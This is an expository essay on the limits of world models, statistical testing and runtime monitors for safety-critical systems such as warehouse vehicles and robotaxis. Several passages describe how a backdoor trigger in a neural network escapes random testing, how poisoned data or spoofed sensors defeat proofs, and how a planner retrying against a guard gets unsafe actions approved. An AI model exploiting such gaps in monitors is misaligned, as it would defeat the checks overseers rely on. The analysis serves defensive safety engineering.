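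Vafa and colleagues tested which kind of knowledge the transformer had by training it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A learner that had organised its predictions around Newton's law should need few examples for this, but the transformer's force predictions were poor. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best matches a set of numbers, to the predicted forces in five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same method recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

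They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that nearly always chose legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly when asked to. But the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one, so the networks had retained as much of the board as the training task required.

Someone who wants only the positions of planets, in solar systems like the simulated ones, can still rely on the model's measured accuracy. But the experiment undermines the inference that the model has learned the correct law because it predicts accurately, and with it any confidence in the model on tasks that depend on the law.

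In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to design choices. The 2025 transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs so that the network learned to correct small errors instead of compounding them. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

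When the network had 100 past positions, the dimensions of the ellipse could be read from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. With only two positions, the force could be read better than the dimensions of the ellipse, at about 0.999. Two positions give the planet's location and velocity, which is enough for Newton's method, but they cannot determine an ellipse, so a network limited to them has to use something like a force. A quantity can be present in a network's activity without playing any part in its predictions, so these readings alone do not show that the network uses it.

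The network with the longer memory also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two designs by their error on held-out orbits would pick the one that fits curves. But if a spacecraft on one of these orbits briefly fired its engine, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would give the wrong path, while a force law applied to two positions after the burn would still give the right one. Liu and colleagues speculate that only force-based models can handle situations unlike their training data.

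### Data recorded under one controller

A detour is an intervention, like firing an engine. The shortest-path transformer failed on detours because all its data came from a single policy of always taking the best turn. Most records of working systems have the same defect, since somebody was already controlling the system when the data was collected.

Suppose that human drivers in the warehouse slow to 4 m/s on damp floors, where b is 4, and drive at 10 m/s on dry floors, where b is 5. The records then contain damp-floor stops of 4 m and dry-floor stops of 15 m. A model that predicts stopping distance from floor condition alone will be accurate as long as these people drive, but it will imply that damp floors are safer. An automated driver that keeps to 10 m/s on a damp floor needs 17.5 m to stop. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) draws the same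 distinction for visibility. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer has to know how the risk changes when only visibility worsens.

Recording more variables doesn't always help. Ghosh warns that a model trained on passive observations of a controlled system also absorbs the habits of its controller, and will generally mispredict other actions. Take a data centre where the temperature depends on the heat load h and the cooling u according to

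T = 20 + 2h − u,

and an existing controller that always sets u equal to h. In every record T = 20 + u, so more cooling goes with higher temperatures. At a load of 5, the room is at 25 degrees. A model fitted to cooling and temperature alone predicts that switching the cooling off will bring it down to 20, when in fact it will rise to 30.

Adding the heat load h to the model doesn't fix it. The controller always sets the cooling u equal to h, so every formula T = 20 + ah + cu with a + c = 1 fits the records perfectly. The true values are a = 2 and c = −1, but the records fit equally well with a = 1 and c = 0, which would mean that cooling has no effect. A longer record under the same controller cannot solve this, because u would still equal h. The simple machine had the same problem, though its cause was the discrepancy rather than the controller's behavior.

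Causal inference has separate notation for the two questions. P(T | u) is the distribution of temperatures when an observer finds the cooling at u, and P(T | do(u)) is the distribution when somebody sets it to u regardless of the load. A planner needs the second to compare actions. Passive data are enough to estimate it if they include every common cause of u and T and if u varied enough at each load. Otherwise someone has to intervene. For example, the operator could toss a coin every ten minutes to decide whether to set the cooling half a unit above or below its usual value. At any given load, the temperature would be one degree lower at the higher setting, which gives c = −1.

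Nudges of half a unit are small enough to be safe, but they show only the effect of small changes. To find out how hot the room gets with no cooling, an operator must either switch the cooling off and measure the temperature, or trust the equation far outside the range of the data.

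## What testing can guarantee, and under which assumptions

An engineer who distrusts the equations can test the vehicle itself instead. Suppose the warehouse team makes 300 stops from 10 m/s, each with an obstacle 17.5 m ahead, and the vehicle never hits one. These stops use the real brake, floor, sensor and software, so a fault in any of them could have caused a collision, even a fault that nobody had thought to model.

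The team can turn this record into a statistical guarantee that bounds the failure rate with stated confidence. Like the braking proof, which depended on an assumption about the brake, this guarantee is a theorem that depends on an assumption about how the team chose its stops.

### Three hundred stops without a collision

Let p be the probability that the vehicle hits the obstacle on any one stop, and suppose that the n stops are independent and share the same p. The probability of n stops without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers rule out every p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

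(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 300 stops the bound is 1%.

The 95% describes the method, not this particular vehicle. If p is above 1%, a run of 300 clean stops happens less than 5% of the time, so a team that always follows this rule will seldom approve such a vehicle. To say how probable it is that this vehicle's p is below 1%, the team would also need to state what it believed about p before the tests.

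A single collision raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 470 stops to claim a bound of 1%. If the team repairs the fault, it has changed the vehicle it tested and should start counting again.

For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per run, the team needs three million runs without a failure. At one run a minute, day and night, that takes 5.7 years. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners, the team needs three billion failure-free hours. That would take about 342,000 years with one machine or 34 years with 10,000.

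### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*: a system whose probability of failure must be at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At that rate, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

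Software usually improves as programmers remove bugs, so one apparent shortcut is to fit a curve to the improvement and extend it. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first bug removed and the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Supplying inputs faster than they arrive in operation shortens the test for some systems. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years. Flight-control software already receives about ten inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves no time. A simulator can run a vehicle faster than real time, but the resulting bound applies only to failures in the simulator.

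Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion after considering a broader range of evidence: bug-removal trends, long periods of testing, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not to the levels that the most critical systems need.

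The best-known version of the argument comes from Kalra and Paddock of RAND, who asked in 2016 whether test driving could show that driverless cars are safe. Americans die in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars do no worse. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

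### What driverless cars have now shown

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from the just over 220 million that Waymo (2026) reported for the end of March. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would have passed RAND's figure in early July.

RAND's calculation assumes no deaths, however, and Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo counts 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 7.75 divided by the distance, or 0.029 per million miles. The human rate is 0.21 per million miles, so the difference is far too large to be luck.

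The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. If none of the three crashes was fatal, the bound on fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the rate RAND used. If one was fatal, the bound rises to about 1.75, and there is not yet enough evidence to show that the cars match the national average.

A perfect record in a single city can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo reports no crashes in this category in three cities, a 100% reduction.

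| City | Million miles | 95% upper bound, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The bound is well below the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, because average human drivers would also have had about a 15% chance of covering the distance driven there without a serious crash.

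Measuring the rate of more common events takes less driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

These results are strong evidence for streets and weather like those the cars have driven in. They are much weaker evidence for other conditions. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get hardly any snow and that its human benchmarks leave out freeways. The record also doesn't test any world model inside the cars separately from the rest of the system, so a poor model combined with a cautious planner could produce the same figures.

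### A margin for a single prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, tests the model's predictions directly. It adds a margin to each prediction and guarantees how often the true value will fall within that margin. It works with any model, from the stopping formula to a neural network, without examining its internals.

Suppose the engineers want a limit that the stopping distance will exceed at most 20% of the time. They proceed as follows:

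1. They make nine stops that they did not use for fitting and record how far each one overran the model's prediction.
2. They sort the overruns, in metres: −0.6, −0.3, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.7.
3. With n stops and an allowed miss rate of α, they take the overrun in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin q is 0.9 m.
4. They add q to every new prediction. If the model predicts 15 m, they state a limit of 15.9 m.

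The guarantee is

P(actual distance ≤ prediction + q) ≥ 1 − α.

This follows from ranking the new stop's overrun among the other nine. If all ten stops come from the same source and their order carries no information, the new overrun is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it is among the eight smallest with probability at least 8/10. Statisticians call this assumption about the stops exchangeability, and it is slightly weaker than independence.

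The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. A worse model has larger overruns and therefore a wider margin, but the coverage is the same. Lower miss rates require more data. For a miss rate of 10%, the engineers would have to use the largest of the nine overruns. They would need at least 19 stops for 5% and at least 999,999 for one in a million.

The 80% coverage is an average over both calibration sets of nine stops and the conditions in which the stops are made. One set in twenty gives a margin that covers less than 57% of future stops, but coverage varies less with larger sets. More data of the same kind does not remove the averaging over conditions. Suppose that 90% of stops are on dry floors and 10% on damp ones. A margin that covers every dry stop and no damp stop has 90% coverage, but it is useless to a driver who can see that the floor is damp.

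The engineers can calibrate damp and dry floors separately if they record enough stops on each. But four speeds, three loads, three states of tyre wear and two kinds of floor make 72 combinations, and each would need its own stops. If a condition varies continuously, as speed does, no method can guarantee coverage with useful margins at every exact value unless it assumes something about how the error changes between values.

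### Testing a new policy before it acts

Each update to a robot or fleet changes the system that earlier tests covered. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes Dejavu, a method that tests every new policy on real data before the policy takes any real action. A policy counts as safe if its average cost, with later costs weighted less, stays under a fixed limit.

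A policy that is already safe operates in the real environment, and the operators record its runs. Meanwhile, they train a candidate in a simulator and then freeze it. To estimate what the candidate would have cost, they reweight the recorded runs. Suppose that at a certain point the old policy brakes early half the time and late half the time, and that early braking costs 0.1 on average and late braking 0.6. The candidate brakes early 80% of the time. Early-braking runs therefore get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and late-braking runs get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is

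0.5 × 1.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.20,

which is what the candidate would cost. When a run contains many decisions, the method multiplies their weights together.

The next step is a test that the operators may check as often as they like. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's average cost is below the limit. After each recorded run, the capital changes by the factor

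1 + λ(m − Y),

where Y is the weighted cost of the run, m is the limit, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true average is m or more, the bets do no better than break even, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the operators deploy the candidate once the capital reaches 20. The word "ever" is important. Someone who repeats an ordinary 95% test after every run, and stops at the first pass, will approve unsafe policies more than 5% of the time.

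An operator who ran this test at 5% on every update would eventually let an unsafe policy through. Dejavu therefore divides a single lifetime allowance for error among all future tests. In the simplest scheme, the tests receive 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on of the allowance, and these fractions never add up to more than 1, however many tests are run. To waste less, the full method transfers a successful test's share to the next test and reuses the recordings from a refused candidate when testing the next one.

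A poor simulator does not weaken the guarantee, because the simulator only produces candidates and every number in the test comes from the real environment. It does make testing take longer, because it produces candidates that are unsafe or barely safe. The unsafe ones will probably fail the test, and the barely safe ones need more recordings. When costs vary widely between runs, halving the gap between a candidate's average cost and the limit roughly quadruples the recordings needed.

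Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu 20 times on each of three tasks, using training simulators they had deliberately made too optimistic. They allowed a 10% chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy, and Dejavu stayed within that allowance. An older method that also tests each candidate was safe but hardly improved its policy. A method that learned directly in the target environment earned more reward but often broke the cost limit. The "real" environments were also simulations, so the experiments don't show how well the assumptions hold on a physical machine.

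Some of those assumptions are demanding. The first policy must be safe, and the operators may not use the current recordings to design the candidate. Runs must be independent and draw their starting states from the same distribution, and the dynamics must never change.

The weights also have to stay below a known cap. If the old policy never drove faster than 4 m/s, reweighting its data cannot show what happens at 10 m/s. Even modest differences between the policies build up, since a factor of 1.6 at each of 20 decisions multiplies to about 12,000. Dejavu cuts off any weight above the cap, which makes the candidate look better than it is. The operators can detect this because the average weight then falls below 1.

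### When the trials are not independent

Suppose the 300 stops came from ten vehicles that made 30 stops each, and that a bad batch of brake pads makes a vehicle fail every time. Each vehicle's 30 stops then carry no more information than one stop, so the team has ten independent trials. Ten clean results show only that fewer than 26% of vehicles are faulty.

Cars in a driverless fleet share software, so a city-wide power cut could disrupt hundreds of them in the same minute. A calculation that treats crashes as independent would therefore understate the uncertainty in the crash rate.

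Butler and Finelli found the same assumption in a popular remedy for software faults, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the computer follows the majority. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and do so independently, they fail together on one in ten billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Confirming by experiment that joint failures are that rare would take as much testing as confirming the same reliability in a single program.

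### When conditions change

Three hundred test stops in August can bound the failure probability under August conditions, but that probability may be higher in January. If no situation becomes more than W times as common as it was in the tests, the failure probability rises by at most a factor of W. Suppose 1% of the August stops were on damp floors and 30% of the January stops will be. Then W is 30, and a 1% bound on the failure probability becomes 30%. If the January stops include a situation that never occurred in August, such as ice in the loading bay, W is infinite and the August tests give no bound.

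Updates to the system can also make past miles less relevant. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a mailing list for safety engineers, still makes sensible use of mileage calculations by testing a safety claim on the assumption that nothing changes and every past mile is relevant. If the miles don't support the claim even then, it is certainly too optimistic.

A system can also stop when it reaches conditions that its training does not cover. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a program that learns to imitate an expert driver in one city and then has to drive in another. The program has full recordings from the first city, but from the second it has only dashcam footage of the expert, with no record of the steering or braking.

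Many policies fit the first city's recordings. One may always brake 15 m from an obstacle, and another may brake earlier when the road is wet. If the expert never drove in rain, the recordings can't show which is right. The program follows one of these policies and checks it against a small set of the others, chosen using the footage. The program stops as soon as one of them would act differently.

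Goel and colleagues prove that such a program rarely stops in the first city. They also prove that in the second city it does almost as well as the expert until it stops, however different the roads are. The basic version requires the expert's own policy to be among the candidates, and the footage has to show the expert driving in the new conditions. The guarantee covers only the program's performance before it stops, so it suits the warehouse vehicle better than a car in the fast lane of a motorway, where stopping is more dangerous.

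### Planners that seek out the model's errors

A planner changes the distribution of cases the model faces, even when the environment stays the same. The board-game model that lacks the tiebreak rule is an example, although the model in the main comparison was written by hand to stand in for a program written by a language model.

Aguilar Martín also tested the real process, in which a language model wrote 20 programs from rules that omitted the tiebreak. Nine passed the check by matching every sampled transition. No program passed when the sample included a game decided by the tiebreak. The nine that passed scored 0.345 against an opponent with the true rules, while evenly matched players scored 0.499. When the language model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

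In this experiment, the check worked whenever the sample contained the relevant case. If a rule decides a fraction r of random games, a check of N games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. With 40 games, that probability is about 1% for a rule that decides 10.7% of games, 36% for one that decides 2.5%, and 77% for one that decides 0.67%.

The statistical guarantee held even for the hidden-information game in which the faulty model lost every match. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 random games without an error show with 95% confidence that the fault affects at most 0.15% of such games. But this bound did not cover games played by a planner, and the planner entered the faulty situation in every match.

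Aguilar Martín proves that a model's error can lower the average score by no more than the probability that the planner's search ever consults the faulty part. Testers should therefore take their cases from the planner's own searches. They would have to collect and test new cases after each correction, because correcting the model changes where the planner searches.

The same thing happens with continuous motion. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, simulated a cart on a track with a small reward to the left and a large one to the right, behind a wall. A model that left out the wall predicted that the cart would coast through to the large reward, so the planner drove the cart into the wall and held it there in every episode. By the paper's analysis, the region that the random check could certify contained only about 2% of the states and actions for which the misled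 planner queried the model.

Tests can more easily miss a model's errors at walls. Suppose that neither the true speed nor the predicted speed can change by more than 1 m/s per metre of track. If the two differ by 1 m/s at some point, they must still differ by more than 0.1 m/s everywhere within 0.45 m of it, so a test anywhere in that stretch will reveal the error. At a wall the speed drops to zero at once, so it no longer obeys this limit and an error can be confined to a much shorter stretch.

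More data helped in the simpler cases. When the recordings included contacts with the cart's wall, or with a similar stop on a pendulum, OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. These models and a second family of models failed in all 156 attempts for a two-dimensional patch that froze anything entering it.

### Inputs chosen by an opponent

Unlike a planner, which finds errors by accident, an attacker looks for them. Suppose someone has tampered with a neural network so that it misbehaves only when 64 particular bits of its input have particular values. A million random tests would have about a 5 in 100 trillion chance of finding this trigger. The testers could correctly report a failure rate below three in a million on random inputs, even though the attacker could make the network fail every time by setting those bits.

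Proof has a clear advantage here, because a verifier that covers every input in a set either finds the trigger or shows that the set contains none, no matter who picks the input. Similarly, an opponent who could vary the vehicle's deceleration from moment to moment between 4 and 6 m/s² still could not make it need more than 17.5 m to stop.

But the protection applies only within the set. A proof that an image classifier tolerates a slight change to every pixel doesn't cover a sticker that changes a few pixels completely. Attackers can also interfere at other points. Wang and colleagues, who treat deliberate attacks separately from ordinary failures, divide a world model's working cycle into six stages, from collecting data to updating the model, and list a published attack on each.

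An attack on the data can give a proof a false premise. If somebody changes every deceleration below 4 m/s² in the braking records to 4.5, a range of 4 to 6 will look more than wide enough. The proof will be valid and its certificate will pass the checker, since both take the range as given. Further tests won't reveal the error if the same person can edit those records too.

An attack on a sensor can cause a crash even when the brakes work and the equations are correct. Suppose the vehicle begins its stop when the measured gap is 17.5 m, and an attacker makes every reading 8 m too long. The true gap is then 9.5 m. The vehicle travels 5 m before the brakes engage and, even braking at the full 5 m/s², hits the obstacle at 7.4 m/s. If the engineers allowed for sensor errors of up to 0.5 m in the model and had the vehicle begin its stop 0.5 m earlier, the new proof would cover any manipulation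 up to that size, but not one of 8 m.

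## Checking the model's assumptions while the system runs

The engineers' braking proof assumes that the brake always delivers at least 4 m/s². Their tests can show that it did so in August on the floors they tried, but neither the proof nor the tests establish that it will do so this morning on a freshly mopped floor. The vehicle can collect some of that evidence itself, because it measures its own speed many times a second. If its speed falls too slowly under braking, the assumption is false.

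A runtime monitor is a program that compares observations with the model's assumptions during use and triggers a fallback, such as an emergency stop, when they disagree. With a monitor, engineers can claim that the vehicle will fall back in time if an observation contradicts the model, rather than that the model is right wherever the vehicle goes. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but saying that the fallback will happen in time is still a claim about the physical world. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme on AI and formal proof, therefore treats monitoring as an extra layer of defence.

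### From a proof to a check on two readings

It isn't obvious what a monitor should compare. If it watches only for the accident, the alarm comes too late. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the comparison from the safety proof. Their running example is a tank that must not overflow. It holds at most m litres and now holds x. A controller sets the net inflow f, in litres per second, and runs again within ε seconds. The method has five steps:

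1. The engineers write a hybrid model and prove it safe. In the model, the controller may choose any f between −1 and (m − x)/ε, and the contents then change at the rate f. Even if the flow continues for the full ε seconds, the tank ends up holding at most m.
2. They define compliance. Two consecutive readings comply with the model if the model has at least one run that leads from the first to the second.
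3. A theorem prover simplifies this definition until only arithmetic on measured values remains. If the contents are x at one reading and x⁺ at the next, t seconds later, the condition is

   −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + ft,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0.

The prover supplies a proof that the model allows any pair of readings that satisfies the formula. At each cycle, the monitor puts the latest readings into the formula. If the formula is false, the system switches to a fallback that the engineers verified along with the model, such as draining the tank.

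If m = 100, ε = 2 and x = 99, the controller may set an inflow of at most 0.5. At that inflow, the tank should hold 100 litres two seconds later. If a leak leaves it at 99.6, the check fails, even though a leak cannot make the tank overflow. Mitsch and Platzer therefore also give a looser model, in which the tank may fill somewhat faster than commanded and drain at any speed. A leak complies with this model, so only filling too fast triggers the fallback.

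If the system started in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive readings has passed the monitor's check, its present state is provably safe. Each pass means that the model could have taken the same step, so together the steps form a run of the model that ends in the present state, and no run of the model ends in an unsafe state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, says that the measured state "inherits the safety proof". The monitor only has to confirm that the model allows the steps the system did take, whereas a sound abstraction has to allow every step the system could take, which nobody can confirm by observation.

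### What ModelPlex proves and what it assumes

ModelPlex adds two checks that look ahead, because past safety doesn't guarantee that the tank will stay safe. The first compares each command with those the model permits before the command reaches the valve. If the model doesn't permit the command, the fallback replaces it immediately. This works for any controller, including a neural network that nobody understands. The second establishes whether the system will stay safe until the next reading even if its physical response differs from the model's by up to a stated amount.

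Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended the chain of proof down to the executable code and tried the result on commodity robots. That leaves the physical assumptions, which concern three things:

- **Sensors.** The basic version treats readings as exact. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, allow each reading to be wrong by up to a known amount, provided that the controller chooses commands that are safe for every true value consistent with the reading. They still assume that no sensor ever exceeds its stated error.
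- **Timing.** Readings must come at most ε seconds apart, and the system's deviation from the model between them must be bounded. If it isn't, the method offers only the earliest possible attempt to limit the damage.
- **The fallback.** The 2018 theorem on recovery from a physical deviation assumes that the fallback takes over from the last state that complied, before the deviation has had any effect. It also assumes that the system follows the model from then on. In practice, the reading that reveals a deviation comes after it has begun, and whatever caused it may still be there.

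### A wet floor

Suppose that a pipe has burst and the brake now delivers only 2 m/s². The vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s when an obstacle appears 17.5 m ahead. It covers 5 m before the brake engages, which leaves 12.5 m. At the obstacle,

v² = 100 − 2 × 2 × 12.5 = 50,

so the vehicle strikes it at about 7 m/s.

A good monitor doesn't prevent this. Suppose it reads the speed every 0.1 s, with an error of at most 0.1 m/s. After 0.2 s of braking, the speed should have fallen by at least 0.8 m/s, but it has fallen by only 0.4 m/s. Errors in two readings can make that drop look like 0.6 m/s at most, so the alarm is certain by then. The alarm doesn't help, because the vehicle's fallback is to brake and it is already braking. It is still moving at 9.6 m/s with 10.5 m left, and on this floor it needs another 23 m to stop.

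The general condition is

detection time + recovery time ≤ time until the harm occurs.

Here the obstacle appears about 2 s before the vehicle reaches it. Detection takes 0.7 s, including the half-second delay, and stopping takes another 4.8 s. Engineers must calculate the recovery time for the conditions that set off the alarm, not for those in the model. This is easy to get wrong because the fallback's proof usually relies on the assumption that has just failed.

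The vehicle could have detected the wet floor earlier. Suppose it regularly slows to 3 m/s in an empty aisle and brakes hard for half a second. On the wet floor its speed falls by 1 m/s, give or take 0.2, so b is between 1.6 and 2.4 m/s². If the vehicle uses the lower figure and limits its speed to 6.7 m/s, it can stop within 17.5 m. The test takes a few seconds and involves almost no danger, since even on this floor the vehicle stops from 3 m/s in a little over 2 m.

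*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends checking during use that the model still applies and that the backup is still feasible. The brake test checks both, but it can miss problems. A vehicle can pass the test and meet a puddle 20 m further on, so the interval between tests has to suit how quickly the floor can change. A test at 3 m/s would also miss brake fade, which appears only in hard stops from high speed.

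### Starting from the worst case

A controller can also assume the worst until measurements justify a less cautious assumption, so that safety doesn't depend on detecting a wrong assumption before it causes harm. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply this to a train that must stop before a fixed point but whose exact braking response is unknown. They prove safety once, for every possible response, and use measurements to narrow the possibilities during the journey. Before each command takes effect, a program called a shield checks whether the train could follow it for one full control cycle and still stop in time, given the weakest braking consistent with the evidence so far. If it couldn't, the shield applies the brakes fully.

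The warehouse vehicle could begin by assuming that its deceleration b may be as low as 2 m/s², which limits it to 7.4 m/s if obstacles can appear 17.5 m ahead. Suppose it then makes 25 independent measurements of b that average 5 m/s², each with a typical error of 0.5 m/s². It can conclude that b is at least 4.5 m/s², with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and travel at up to 10.5 m/s.

Feng and colleagues add rules against cherry-picking. The software that weights the measurements must do so before seeing their values, and no measurement may count in more than one cycle. Each inference also uses up part of a fixed allowance for error.

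In the basic version, the unknown quantities never change, so the bounds can only tighten. A vehicle that made its 25 measurements on a dry floor would still rely on 4.5 m/s² after rolling onto a wet one. For a track whose slope varies, Feng and colleagues loosen the bound as the train moves, at a rate set by the greatest change in slope per metre. This suits a railway, where the slope changes gradually, but a vehicle's grip can change completely at the edge of a puddle.

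### A simple model that can veto a learned one

A planner built on a large learned model may be far too complicated to prove safe, but the program that checks its proposals can be much simpler. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a monitor that decides whether the learned controller may stay in control, and a small verified controller that takes over when it may not. Ghosh suggests a similar design for power grids, data centres and chemical plants, in which a learned world model proposes actions and a small model with certified error bounds approves or vetoes each one. Ghosh has not built such a system, and notes that guards of this kind depend on a monitor that someone can verify.

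Learned models can also help check themselves. Ghosh points to a face-recognition system from 1991 that compressed each picture into a few numbers, reconstructed it, and rejected the picture if the reconstruction was poor, because it was probably not a face. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists recent robots that use a learned model to predict the next state and then compare the prediction with the state they observe. One inspection system uses conformal prediction to separate successes, known kinds of failure and unfamiliar cases. These checks can reveal problems, but passing one gives less assurance than passing a ModelPlex check, because there is no safety proof that would then apply to the robot's state.

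A separate guard is attractive because it can let developers replace the planner without redoing the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this is true. They show that a common design, in which the planner submits another proposal whenever the guard refuses one, fails. If the guard wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions, its errors are independent, and every proposal is unsafe, the chance that it approves at least one is 40% within ten proposals and 92% within fifty. The planner doesn't have to be malicious, since many planners normally try again after a refusal.

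The remedy is for the guard to fix the whole set of permitted actions before it receives any proposal, and to limit the probability that this set contains even one unsafe action. For the vehicle, the guard would set a speed limit in advance instead of judging each proposed speed. Retrying then cannot raise the chance of an unsafe action being permitted above that limit on the probability. Wan and colleagues prove that limiting this probability is both necessary and sufficient to limit the chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal, whatever planner is used. To extend the guarantee to a whole run, they also require a certified fallback and a planner that can control the motors only through the guard.

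They also prove a limit on guards. Suppose that clear ice and a dry floor look identical to the vehicle's sensors, and that 10 m/s is safe only on the dry floor. If the guard allows 10 m/s on ice at most 1% of the time, it must refuse that speed on a dry floor at least 99% of the time. More computation can't change this, because the guard receives the same readings in both cases. A brake test can change it, because the test produces different readings on the two floors.

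### Stopping when the dynamics are unfamiliar

Goel and colleagues devised a stopping rule that lets a program act only while a small set of policies agree. The rule needs no explicit model of the environment. It has one bound on false stops in the training environment and another on extra loss before stopping in the new one. For deterministic policies, both bounds shrink with the inverse square root of the number of recordings, so halving them takes four times as many recordings.

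For 1,000 candidate policies, the theorem requires about 100,000 recordings from the training environment and nearly a million from the new one to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that false stops stay below 5% and the extra cost stays below 5% of the maximum. In experiments, Goel and colleagues used a simplified version of the method and only 30 labelled demonstrations. An expert took over whenever the program stopped, and the researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the unaided program and the expert this closed.

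| Task | Change in the new environment | False stops in training environment | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 1.6% | 51% |

The rule evidently detects many changes without stopping often in familiar conditions. But its way of choosing the policies made a clear difference only for the pendulum. In the other four tasks, policies picked at random from the same pool did about as well. How the rule measured disagreement mattered more in Space Invaders, where the policies choose their actions partly by chance. With false stops held to 5%, the rule closed 68% of the gap when it added up the differences between the policies' action probabilities at each step,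 but only 4% when it counted how often their most likely actions differed.

The rule did poorly when the change did not lead to unfamiliar states. With the walker's motors at 60% of normal torque, it closed only 11–14% of the gap. After a single shove at the start, it closed none, because the later states resembled those in training. In a variant of Space Invaders, the handover came too late to meet the detection-time condition, which made the result worse than with no handover. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that nothing limits how often the program stops in the new environment, and that they assume an expert who can take over instantly and without penalty. Even stopping is not instant, since a vehicle moving at 10 m/s on the wet floor needs 25 m after the brake engages.

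### Errors that the monitor cannot see in time

Small deviations can add up even when every two consecutive readings are consistent. Suppose a model assumes an approaching aircraft flies at constant speed, and the sensor may be wrong by up to 10 m/s. Readings of 200, 215 and 230 m/s pass a check on consecutive pairs, since each differs from the last by less than the 20 m/s that sensor error could explain. Mitsch and Platzer also keep a running range for the true speed. The first reading puts it between 190 and 210, and the second narrows that to between 205 and 210. The third puts it at 220 or more, which is outside that range, so the monitor raises the alarm.

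Keeping a history of readings doesn't reveal a constant error. If an attacker makes every gap reading 8 m too long, the readings still shrink by the distance the vehicle travels, so they fit the model perfectly. A second, independent sensor would expose the error. But if the monitor and the fallback both use the faulty sensor, they fail together. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared models and shared timing can also make safeguards fail together, and recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately.

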